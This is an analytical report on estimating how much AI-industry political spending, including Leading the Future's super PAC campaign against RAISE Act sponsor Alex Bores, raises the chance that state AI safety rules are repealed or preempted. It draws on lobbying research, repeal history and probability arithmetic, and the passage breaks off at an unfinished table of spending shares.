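# Estimating how much extra industry spending raises the chance that AI safety rules are blocked or repealed

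## What is being estimated, and the ideas it needs

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that require AI developers to guard against serious harm from their systems, for instance by publishing safety plans or reporting accidents to a government. Companies that must obey such a rule can spend money on politics to get rid of it. Economists and political scientists have long studied whether such spending works, mostly in the United States, where disclosure laws produce the best data. An analyst who wants to know the political risk that a new rule creates has to use their results to estimate how much the extra money raises the probability that somebody will undo the rule.

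One case is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which covers frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of them, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

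In August 2025, between the vote and the signature, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network began with around $100 million and campaigns for a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress (NOTUS, *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*).

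To estimate how much more likely the act's repeal has become, a supporter of the act needs to know the *induced spending*, which is opposition spending that would not have happened without the rule or the campaign for it. The $100 million is a poor starting point because Leading the Future opposes state AI rules in general and its founders put up the money before the act was law, so some of it would have come whatever New York did.

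### The target

*Reversal* means the repeal, suspension, override or serious weakening of a rule already adopted. One form of it is *preemption*, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. A national rulebook of the kind Leading the Future wants could reverse the RAISE Act without a single vote in New York's legislature. The quantity to estimate is a difference between two probabilities:

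Δ = P(reversal with the induced spending) − P(reversal without it)

The term after the minus sign is the *baseline probability*. Both terms need to cover the same stated period, such as five years from adoption, because almost any rule is more likely to be reversed within ten years than within two. For a rule still under debate, the analyst replaces reversal with *blocking*, which means that opponents stop the proposal before it is adopted.

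Both probabilities concern the same rule, facing the same legislature over the same years, so Δ is quite different from a comparison between rules that attracted a lot of money and rules that attracted little. Nobody can observe Δ directly, because only one of the two histories will happen. In their review of the field, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2019) say the crux of the whole literature is the policy that officials would have made without a company's influence. They add that companies often lobby to stop something, and success then leaves no trace because the law stays as it was.

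### Why dollars are not the answer

The supporters of a rule do not pay the companies' political bills. They lose something only if the rule falls, and then they lose whatever good it would have done from that day on. So the expected cost to them is

cost = Δ × V

where V is the value the rule would have delivered after the reversal date. Take a rule that would do 10 units of good a year for ten years, in whatever unit its supporters use. A reversal at the end of year four destroys 60 units and leaves the first 40 untouched. If induced spending raises the chance of that reversal by 3 percentage points, the expected cost is 1.8 units. It is 1.8 units whether the companies spent $1 million or $100 million to get there.

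Under the same formula, if Congress replaced the state rule with a federal one that did half as much good, V would be 30 and the expected loss 0.9. Other things equal, blocking a rule does more harm than reversing it later, because all 100 units are lost. If the date of reversal is uncertain, the analyst estimates the change in probability for each year, multiplies it by the value remaining at that date, and adds up the results. Some of the yearly changes may be negative, because spending can bring forward a reversal that would have happened later anyway. The sum then counts only the value lost between the earlier date and the later one.

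Bores's race shows that heavy spending can produce a small Δ. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in a Democratic primary in June 2026, and Bores lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes. If Lasher would vote on preemption much as Bores would have, the result barely changed the probability of reversal through that seat. It may have had a larger effect by frightening other politicians, which is harder to measure.

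It is also a mistake to treat a small Δ as harmless. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, measured what energy companies gain from lobbying with a similar subtraction, the expected payoff with lobbying minus the expected payoff without it. Kang put the average value of a policy to an interest group at over $500 million. One percentage point of probability is then worth more than $5 million to the group, so companies can sensibly pay for changes too small to show up in a list of wins and losses. Likewise, if a safety rule is worth that much to its supporters, each percentage point added to the chance that it is blocked or repealed is an expected loss to them of more than $5 million.

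### The kinds of political money

*Lobbying* is the largest kind of political spending in most years. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) defines it as the private transfer of information between interest groups and politicians or their staff. The money pays for the people who gather and deliver the information, and none goes to the politician. The paper reports that interest groups spent $3.5 billion on lobbying the federal government in 2012, about five times their annual campaign spending.

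Lobbying can change the text of a law, including provisions that few people are watching. In an example from Kang, a 2008 bill to promote domestic energy production failed, but Congress passed its solar energy tax credit as part of the bailout of the financial industry. A preemption clause could likewise be added to an unrelated bill. De Figueiredo and Richter report that lobbyists mostly work on allies and on legislators who might go either way, and leave staunch opponents alone. Lobbyists can therefore probably do little against a rule that has a large, firm majority behind it.

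*Contributions to candidates* are gifts to a campaign, and federal law keeps them small. Corporations may not give from their own funds, but they may set up a political action committee, or PAC, which collects money from executives, shareholders and their families and can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election (Congressional Research Service, *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns*, 2024). An individual can give a candidate $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle (Congressional Research Service, *The State of Campaign Finance Policy*, 2025). States make their own rules for state races. A contribution of this size may help a company get a meeting but is unlikely to do much more. Because of the caps, a company that increases its federal political spending tenfold has to put most of the increase somewhere else.

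*Super PAC spending* is one such place. A super PAC pays for "independent expenditures", which are advertisements and other messages that openly call for a candidate's election or defeat and are made without the candidate's involvement. Bombardini and Trebbi count 83 super PACs that spent $60 million in 2010, and close to 2,400 groups that spent over $800 million in the 2018 election cycle. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, but super PACs and other outside groups still may not coordinate with candidates, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

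This money can change who sits in a legislature, or how sitting members behave if they fear becoming the next target. To cause a reversal, the spending has to change an election result or frighten a sitting member, that politician has to have a vote that matters, and the vote has to come within the stated period.

*Issue advertising* praises or attacks a policy, or a politician's stand on it, without telling anyone how to vote. A typical ad urges viewers to call their senator. It can make a vote for repeal safer or riskier for the senator, and it can draw attention to a fight the companies would have been better off keeping quiet. Some groups that pay for political messages are nonprofits that don't have to disclose their donors, so an estimate of induced spending from public records will tend to be too low.

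### Why existing rules survive, and why win rates mislead

*Status quo bias* is the tendency of existing policy to survive attempts to change it, whichever side defends it. The standard evidence comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change*, in which the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that each side's resources had little relation to who won. A Cato Institute review of the book gives reasons why so little changed. Policymakers have limited attention and face far more demands for new policy than they can take up. In old disputes, everyone already knows the arguments. Defenders of current policy can also point to the uncertainty of any change, which is effective because policymakers give more weight to losses than to gains.

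This advantage shifts to a law's supporters once the law is adopted. Until Hochul signed the RAISE Act, opponents only had to keep New York from adopting such a law. Now they need Albany, Congress, the courts or the White House to act against it. The supporters' advantage is probably smaller before a law takes effect, because companies have not yet built their procedures around it.

Status quo bias is a reason to set the baseline probability low, but the effect of spending on that probability has to be estimated separately. Company spending might double a rule's chance of reversal from 3% to 6%, for example, and the rule would still most likely survive. A long period of stability also doesn't guarantee that the next one will be stable. When policy did change in the Baumgartner study, the change was often large and sudden.

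The other idea is *strategic selection*, the bias in a record of wins and losses that arises because groups choose where to spend by how likely, hard or valuable a win is. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, as a model for the AI funds. After the November 2026 elections, Fairshake's spokesman advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. The 92% mostly measures Fairshake's skill at picking favorites. Even the 10 out of 18 doesn't measure the effect of money, since some of those ten candidates would have won without it.

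Selection can also make money look useless. *Endogenous Cost Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Cameron, 2006) found, from over 50,000 observations of annual lobbying expenditures, that groups spend more when their "enemies" control the legislature. Suppose companies fight only the well-defended rules, and their spending raises the chance that those rules are reversed from 2% to 6%. The weakly defended rules, which the companies ignore, are reversed 10% of the time. A researcher who compares the two groups will see 6% with spending and 10% without, and may conclude that corporate money protects regulation, even though it tripled the risk to the rules the companies fought.

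### Percentage points, percent and odds

A rise from 2% to 6% is a rise of 4 *percentage points*, or 200 *percent*. The cost formula uses percentage points, so spending that triples the risk may still add only a small expected loss.

Many statistical studies report their results in *odds*, which are the chance of an event divided by the chance of its absence. A 7% chance of reversal has odds of 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.075. An *odds ratio* is the factor by which the odds change. If induced spending has an odds ratio of 2, the odds go from 0.075 to about 0.15, and to get back to a probability one divides the odds by one plus the odds: 0.15 / 1.15 is about 13%. So Δ is roughly 6 percentage points. Now apply the same odds ratio to a rule with a 50% chance of reversal. Its odds are 1, they double to 2, and 2 / 3 is 67%, which makes Δ about 17 points. In one line, for a baseline probability p and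 an odds ratio k:

new probability = kp / (1 − p + kp)

Working in odds is practical because it keeps the answer between 0 and 100%. Doubling a 60% probability gives an impossible 120%, while doubling its odds gives 75%. An odds ratio of 2 roughly doubles the probability only when the baseline is low; at 50%, it raises the probability to about 67%. Applying an odds ratio from an easy fight to a hard one assumes that money multiplies the odds by the same factor in both, a convenient assumption that should be checked.

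The analyst first defines what counts as reversal and over what period, and sets the baseline probability. The analyst then works out the induced spending and divides it among lobbying, elections and other channels. Next, the analyst takes a range of odds ratios, or of direct changes in probability, from research on each channel, applies it to the baseline to get Δ, and multiplies Δ by V to get the cost. Finally, the analyst tests the method on fights over AI rules that have already ended.

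## Defining the reversal and setting its probability before extra spending

Whether opponents of the Affordable Care Act ever reversed it depends on what counts as a reversal. The act, the 2010 US health insurance law often called Obamacare, withstood more than 70 repeal attempts in Congress and more than 2,000 legal challenges in its first decade, according to Scheffler (2024). But in 2017 Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to $0. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, calls this an amendment. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, call it the repeal of the individual mandate, the act's requirement to have insurance. The act as a whole survived, but an analyst who counts serious weakening as a reversal would probably record one.

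The definition of reversal can change the probability enormously. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010) put the chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one provision of the health care act at 52% if Republicans won only the House and 59% if they won both chambers. For the Congress after that, under full Republican control, the figure was 69%. The same article called repeal of the entire act unlikely. The estimates for repealing at least one provision were high mainly because the act had perhaps 1,300 of them. A short AI safety rule has far fewer provisions, so those percentages shouldn't be applied to it.

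### The events and who can stop them

A *veto point* is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a change. For a state AI rule, veto points include legislative committees and the governor, though a legislature can usually override a governor's veto with a large enough majority.

| Event | Who must act | Veto points in the opponents' way |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Either chamber of the legislature, or the governor, refuses | None; one refusal is enough |
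| Outright repeal | Both chambers and the governor | Three |
| Preemption by Congress | House, Senate and president | Three, and the Senate usually needs 60 of 100 votes |
| Delay | Both chambers and the governor, or a court | Three by legislation; one in court, subject to appeal |
| Weakening by amendment | Both chambers and the governor | Three, but the change can go into another bill |
| Non-enforcement | The official who enforces the rule, or the legislature that funds the work | Often one |

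Repeal and amendment go through the same formal steps, but repeal is harder. Ragusa and Nate Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years as a repeal, an amendment, a reauthorization, a spending bill or a new law. After controlling for many other features of the bills, they found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber and less likely to become law. Ragusa explains this partly by how little a repeal leaves legislators to bargain over. They can keep the law or go back to whatever came before it, while the sponsors of an amendment can keep adjusting the text until enough members agree. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, note that Congress strengthens some major laws soon after passage and weakens others, so the estimate should count only the amendments that weaken a law.

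Non-enforcement is the easiest event to miss, because the rule remains law. States shared the duty of enforcing Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, but Mayhew and Yan report that in 1926 their legislatures spent eight times as much on enforcing fish and game laws as on enforcing Prohibition. The Hawaii Legislature's *SB 1499* (2025) would have ended a state commission's power to penalize electric companies for missing the renewable energy standards, while leaving the standards in place. It did not pass in 2025, but if it had, a database of repealed standards would not have recorded the change.

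Repeal, amendment and delay do different amounts of damage, so it is better to estimate them separately than to treat them as a single yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a rule has 60 units of value left. A 2-percentage-point increase in the chance of outright repeal reduces the rule's expected value by 1.2 units. A 5-point increase in the chance of an amendment that destroys 40% of the rule's value also reduces it by 1.2 units, since the amendment would destroy 24 units and 5% of 24 is 1.2. A delay loses whatever value the rule would have produced in the meantime. To avoid counting the same loss twice, the analyst has to define the events so that they don't overlap.

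### How adoption swaps the sides

Before a rule passes, the companies are defending the status quo, so a single veto is enough for them to win. If two chambers and a governor must all agree, and each is independently as likely to say yes as no, the bill passes with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, and the companies block it 87.5% of the time. If it does pass, and the same three bodies later consider repeal on the same terms, the companies win only 12.5% of the time, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. In practice the three decisions are rarely independent, because one party often controls all three bodies, and that makes both passage and repeal more likely than this arithmetic suggests.

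Ragusa argues that laws also create their own defenders. Intel stood to receive an estimated $8.5 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories, and companies like it will fight to keep the money. People who would lose a government benefit resist too. The party that passed a law defends it to protect the party's reputation, whether or not the law works well.

Much of this does not apply well to AI safety rules. A subsidy gives a lot to a few companies and spreads the cost over all taxpayers, whereas a safety rule puts its costs on a few developers and spreads its benefits over the public, most of whom will never notice them. Repealing the rule would therefore help a small, well-organized group at the expense of a large, scattered one, which usually makes legislation easier to pass. This is a reason to set the baseline probability somewhat higher for a safety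 rule than for a spending program. However, companies that have already paid to comply may care less about repeal, which is a reason to set it lower.

A rule with a *sunset clause* doesn't give its supporters the full advantage of the status quo, because it expires on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. To renew it, supporters must win at every veto point again, while companies can block renewal at any one of them. The baseline for a period that includes the expiry date should be the chance that renewal fails, plus the smaller chance that opponents repeal the rule before then.

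A rule that is not yet in force, like the RAISE Act in the year after its signing, is also more exposed to reversal. Opponents can ask for a later start date, which sounds modest and takes nothing away from anyone who already relies on the rule.

Executive orders are weaker still on paper. A president can amend or revoke an earlier order by issuing a new one, as the political scientist Sharece Thrower notes on the regulation blog Notice & Comment. No one else has to agree, and elections change who is president. Even so, later presidents have revoked only about a quarter of executive orders. But many of the rest are too dull to be worth revoking, and an AI order that one party dislikes is unlikely to be left in place for that reason.

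Blocking a rule may only delay it. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* that local land conservation measures that barely fail in referendums often come back and pass. If a rule worth 10 units a year for ten years passes three years late, with the same end date, the loss is 30 units rather than 100.

### From a yearly chance to a chance over several years

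Let h be the chance of reversal in a year, given that the rule has survived so far. If h is constant, the rule survives one year with probability 1 − h and T years with probability (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. So

P(reversal within T years) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

| Chance per year | Over four years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8% | 18.3% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 40.1% |

A 2% yearly risk over ten years produces about the same total risk as a 5% yearly risk over four. Adding up the yearly risks is fairly accurate when they are small and the period is short, but otherwise it overstates the total. For a 5% yearly risk over ten years, adding gives 50%, while the actual total is about 40%.

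The formula counts years rather than attempts because repeated attempts may not be independent. The Affordable Care Act survived 70 repeal attempts, but President Obama would have vetoed any repeal that reached him before 2017, so the change of president affected the act's prospects more than dozens of earlier votes had.

The yearly chance isn't constant either. The 2010 LegBranch article tracked landmark federal laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 and found that their risk of losing a provision rose for about ten years and then declined. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that repeals come in spikes, mostly when a united majority returns to power after a long time in the minority. In its model, a one standard deviation rise in Republican unity roughly tripled the probability of repeal when the party took both chambers in 1995. Greater unity made no difference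 for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

If the chance of reversal differs from year to year, the analyst multiplies the yearly survival chances together and subtracts the result from 1. For example, if a rule faces a 1% chance of reversal in each of two years under a friendly legislature, then 5% in each of two years under a hostile one, the total chance of reversal is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 11.5%. A constant 3% a year gives almost the same total. The timing still affects the expected loss, because most of the risk comes late, when a reversal would destroy less value.

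Party control offers a rough way to adjust h. LegBranch estimated that divided government cuts the risk of repeal by 25%, and that the risk falls by another 20% if the party that passed the law still holds at least one chamber. Together, these would reduce a yearly risk of 5% to 3%. The adjustments are probably in the right direction, but their size is doubtful. The estimates come from federal laws and count the loss of one provision as a repeal, and Ragusa's later work with Birkhead found that unified government only weakly predicts successful repeals.

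### One act of Congress, many state rules

States have already faced this risk over labor law. Section 14b of the Taft–Hartley Act, a federal law of 1947, lets states pass "right-to-work" laws, which forbid contracts that make union membership a condition of employment. Nineteen states had such laws when the campaign to repeal Section 14b reached its decisive stage in Congress in 1965, according to Mayhew and Yan. Repeal would have endangered all nineteen states' laws at once, but it failed, so all of them were spared.

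Suppose ten states each have one AI safety rule. Over four years, each state has a 5% chance of repealing its rule, independent of the others, and there is a 10% chance that Congress preempts all ten. A rule survives only if neither happens, so its chance of reversal is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5%. The expected number of reversals is 1.45.

If each of the ten rules had an independent 14.5% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all of them would be about four in a billion. With a shared risk of preemption, it is at least 10%. The chance of losing none also rises, from about 21% to 54%. Passing the same rule in more states therefore gives less protection against losing them all than supporters might think. If Congress did preempt all ten, a researcher would have evidence about only one decision.

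If New York's rule provokes companies to spend on a campaign for preemption, that spending also endangers the other nine states' rules. The expected loss from New York's rule then includes the increase in the probability of preemption multiplied by the value of all ten rules minus the value of the federal replacement.

### What close referendums show about persistence

The best evidence on how long policies last comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who tracked more than 800 state policies that US voters decided in close referendums since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reprints the abstract. Because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to last, Freitas-Groff separated the effect of passage from that of popularity with a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Measures that got 50.5% and 49.5%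 of the vote should be about equally popular on average, so a large difference in what happens to them afterwards is probably due to passage itself.

Passing raised the chance that the policy was in operation 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the measures that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The gap began at 100 points and shrank to about 40, but only about a third of that shrinkage came from repeal. The rest came from failed measures that passed later, so the 40-point effect does not mean that only 40% of the policies survived or that 60% were repealed.

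The study's figures give a low repeal rate. If a little over 20% of the policies had been repealed after 100 years, the average rate is about 0.2% a year, or 0.9% over four years. Repeals may well have come early, but even if all of them came in the first 20 years, the rate in that period would have been only about 1.1% a year.

These figures are probably too low for an AI safety rule. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as surviving if some version of it was still in place, so the count would miss many of the weakening amendments discussed above. The explanation that best fits the data is that policies persist because people stop paying attention after the vote, and policies likely to attract later interest persisted somewhat less. A well-funded repeal campaign aims to keep people paying attention. The referendums also covered every kind of policy, and most of those policies presumably never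 faced organized, well-funded opposition.

### Rules under organized attack

For rules that did have such enemies, Mayhew and Yan examine what they consider the three major drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure passed by Congress. They chose these partly by counting newspaper articles that mention both "Congress" and "repeal". The drive against Prohibition succeeded in 1933, fourteen years after the states ratified it. The drive against the Taft–Hartley Act failed in 1949, narrowed to Section 14b, failed again in 1965 and then lapsed. The drive against the Affordable Care Act began in 2010 and failed in 2017.

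Prohibition was the one that was repealed, although it had by far the most veto points protecting it. It was part of the Constitution, so its repeal needed two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. An analyst can count veto points to find how much agreement a reversal requires, but not how likely that agreement is.

These campaigns lasted so long mostly because their supporters felt strongly and were concentrated in certain states. In all three fights, rural states tended to oppose urban ones. Opponents who lost in Washington still won in some states. New York repealed its state Prohibition enforcement law in 1923, ten years before national repeal. Officials in 26 states sued over the Affordable Care Act, and after the Supreme Court let states refuse to expand Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, 22 had declined to do so as of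 2015.

The campaigns also had the support of the Democratic Party, whose national platforms called for the repeal of all or part of Taft–Hartley nine times between 1948 and 1980. Democrats had their own motive, since unions help them win elections. One study that Mayhew and Yan cite found that right-to-work laws cut the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 percentage points.

Crises can also change the chance of a reversal. The First World War helped Prohibition pass, and the Great Depression helped bring about its repeal, partly because a legal liquor industry was expected to create jobs and tax revenue. A recession might likewise help repeal an AI rule that companies blame for lost investment, while a serious AI accident would more likely protect the rule.

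Money can pay for lawsuits and advertisements in many states, but it cannot easily create a regional grievance or an economic depression. An industry campaign that wins over a national party threatens a rule much more than an equally expensive one that does not.

### Choosing the baseline

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major repeals of federal laws from 1877 to 2012, about 1.3 per Congress. To turn that count into a risk per law, we would have to divide it by the number of major laws in force. The referendum study has the denominator, so we use its figure of 0.2% to 1.1% a year for rules in general.

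The rate for rules under attack is a much cruder estimate. From adoption to the end of the main fight, the three repeal drives took about 14 years for Prohibition, 18 for Section 14b and 7 for the Affordable Care Act. One repeal in 39 years is 2.6% a year, or 10% over four years. Counting the years through 2025 for the two surviving measures lowers the rate to about 0.9% a year. With only three cases, one success is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. The sample also leaves out successful repeals that drew less attention. Between 1995 and 2000, for example, Republican Congresses repealed the national speed limit and the Glass–Steagall Act, which had separated ordinary banks from investment banks.

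A reasonable starting point is a 2% chance per year that a safety rule companies are actively fighting is repealed outright. The figure should be higher if reversal also includes preemption, serious weakening and non-enforcement. The 5% in the table above is a guess at that higher figure, so it is worth testing 2% and 10% as well. Most lobbying disputes end without any change in policy. In the Baumgartner study, this was true of 58 of 98 issues after four years, but that count includes proposals as well as rules in force. Kang's model of energy lobbying implies another baseline, and fights over AI rules that have already ended provide a check.

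The baseline has to leave out induced spending, but the historical rate for rules under attack already reflects whatever opponents spent in response to those rules. An analyst who takes 10% over four years as the baseline and then applies an odds ratio for spending therefore counts some of the spending twice. If induced spending had raised the odds of repeal by half in those fights, the four-year chance without it would have been about 7%. The baseline should still be higher than the rate for uncontested rules, because groups such as Leading the Future would campaign even without the induced spending.

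## Estimating how much spending the rule induced and where it goes

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 US elections ran from tens of millions of dollars to more than $200 million, depending on what they counted. None of them measures the spending a rule induced. To estimate that, an analyst has to subtract what companies would have spent anyway, divide the rest among the political fights it funds, exclude money not yet spent, and account for how the rule's supporters respond.

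### What the totals count

Most of the money comes from two opposing networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future's biggest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its main funder is the AI company Anthropic, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Anthropic is therefore paying to defend safety rules that it must obey, so not all AI company money should be counted as opposition.

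Many spending totals combine the two sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts gifts from AI companies and their leaders at over $180 million, including Anthropic's. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, a total that also covers both sides.

Totals for money raised are much larger than totals for money spent. By the end of June 2026 the two networks had spent at least $44 million on congressional candidates, out of more than $200 million they said they had raised, according to CNBC (2026). The figures for Leading the Future alone vary nearly as much:

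| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced around the launch, August 2025 | About $100 million |
| Raised by April 2026, by its own account | Over $140 million |
| Raised, according to federal filings | $80.8 million |
| Spent for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million |
| Left at the end of the 2026 cycle | Just over $20 million |

The $140 million comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It exceeds the total in the filings by about $60 million, probably because it includes pledges and money for Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. If the network had $100 million and has $20 million left, it has spent $80 million, and less than half of that appears as spending on federal candidates. Some of the rest presumably went to staff, consultants and state races. For example,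 the public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that the network has funded a PAC that supports Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

Adding up the committees' own spending reports would count some money twice. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) shows that the lead committee had spent $24.4 million by the end of March 2026, but $20 million of that was transfers to its affiliates, Think Big and American Mission. The affiliates report the same money again when they spend it on advertisements.

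Unspent money may still frighten legislators, but the analyst should count it in the period when the network spends it and account for the fear separately.

### What companies would have spent anyway

Lobbying shows why this subtraction is hard. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The increase is about $2.8 million a quarter, or $11 million a year, but the rule may not have induced all of it.

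Some of the increase in lobbying surely reflects the industry's growth. Campaign Legal Center puts the revenue of the American AI market at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some metrics, already above $100 billion in 2026. Lobbying by the three companies grew more slowly, so growth alone could account for the increase. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because companies don't usually raise their lobbying in proportion to sales.

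The companies also have other interests in Washington. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that AI labs have been lobbying on antitrust and puts Meta's federal lobbying at $5.9 million in the same quarter. POGO notes that federal agencies decide on contracts and regulatory approvals worth a lot to these firms, and that members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI. The companies had just lost major lawsuits when Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million of lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first quarter of 2026.

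In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google and Microsoft also develop AI, so their spending should have risen too if new AI rules were driving the increase. Since it stayed flat, the comparison weakly suggests that much of the increase came from young companies setting up permanent offices in Washington. But Google and Microsoft may have moved lobbyists they already employed onto AI rules, which would be new opposition that the totals don't show.

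Federal lobbying reports list the issues a company worked on but don't divide the money among them. They also leave out state lobbying, a serious omission when studying a state law. Each state has its own disclosure rules, and companies that lobby in Albany report it to New York, so an analyst studying the RAISE Act has to go through the New York filings company by company and can't scale down a national total.

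State election money has the same problem. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists two dormant Meta committees, one holding $45 million and the other, for California, holding $20 million. It puts Meta's actual spending at $1.9 million. Trackers built only on federal election filings would miss state committees like these. Federal filings may also leave out a good deal. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint the group filed in May 2026, alleging that Think Big and American Mission hid how they spent their money by paying through shell companies.

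### Did safety laws bring in the super PAC money?

The best evidence that safety rules prompted the spending is the founders' stated aim of replacing state rules with a national one. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) links their donations to a Silicon Valley effort to fend off a growing patchwork of state rules. But those rules cover much more than safety. Citation Needed mentions consumer protection and liability rules among those the network wants to override.

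The timing also fits, at least for New York. The US Senate stripped a preemption provision from a bill in July 2025, after the state legislature voted on the RAISE Act and before Leading the Future launched. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan 2026) describes the industry's election spending as following that defeat. The network's choice of Bores as its first target also suggests that the spending was a response to the act.

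The timing fits California's laws less well. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, alarmed much of the industry, but no fund of this size appeared while the bill was being debated. SB 53, a milder successor, became law only after Leading the Future had launched, so the founders could have been responding to the bill but not to its passage. Campaign Legal Center dates the industry's heavy political spending from late 2024, when companies were courting Donald Trump's incoming administration. Neither state had a safety law for frontier models then.

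Between SB 1047 and the creation of Leading the Future, the crypto industry's fund, Fairshake, seemed to succeed. It spent $135 million on the 2024 elections, and favorable regulation followed, according to Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed both Fairshake and Leading the Future. After seeing Fairshake's apparent success, AI investors might well have set up their own fund whatever New York did.

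The crypto industry also kept spending after the government became friendly to it, and it still wanted legislation from Congress. Eight months before the 2026 midterms, it had already moved at least $288 million toward them, according to White's *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*. AI companies want a national framework, data centers and cheap power, so they too would probably have had reasons to spend without any state safety law.

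The prospect of state regulation probably accounts for a large part of Leading the Future's money. Half is a reasonable guess, but 20% or 80% would be hard to rule out.

How much of the spending to attribute to one law depends on the decision being made. Suppose ten states pass safety laws and any one of them would have been enough to make the founders start the fund. Repealing New York's law would then remove none of the money, while repealing all ten would remove all of it. A legislator deciding whether to add an eleventh law should therefore count none of the money, and an organization deciding whether to campaign in all ten states should count all of it. Dividing the money equally among the ten laws makes the shares add up to the total but doesn't measure what each law caused.

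### Dividing the money among fights

The ads reveal little about which fight the money serves. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* (Eth) explains that the ads avoid AI on purpose. The funders want politicians to side with them, and the ads focus on whatever voters care about most.

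Looking at whom the money supports or attacks is more useful. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of its $37.3 million (22%) against Alex Bores. This spending is the most clearly connected to the RAISE Act, though the act was already law by then and defeating Bores could not repeal it. Another $2.51 million, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026), came from an arm of the network set up to help candidates who favor data centers. That money should probably not be counted as spending against safety rules. Most of the remaining races are harder to classify, because a member of Congress who owes the network a favor can return it on preemption, energy or taxes.

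Without the RAISE Act, the network might have spent the $8.2 million attacking somebody else. The money still counts as induced opposition to the RAISE Act, because the network would not otherwise have aimed it at that law's sponsor. But in that case other rules faced $8.2 million less in opposition spending, and anyone adding up the effects on all state rules has to subtract that amount from the spending against those other rules.

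Spending on federal preemption should be divided among the state laws that prompted it, but only once. Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign for preemption. If ten state laws prompted the campaign equally, New York's law induced $1 million of the spending. That $1 million goes toward overriding all ten laws, so the analyst shouldn't divide it by ten again when estimating the risk to New York's law.

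### From $100 million to one rule

The table applies three shares to the $100 million that Leading the Future announced. All of the shares are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
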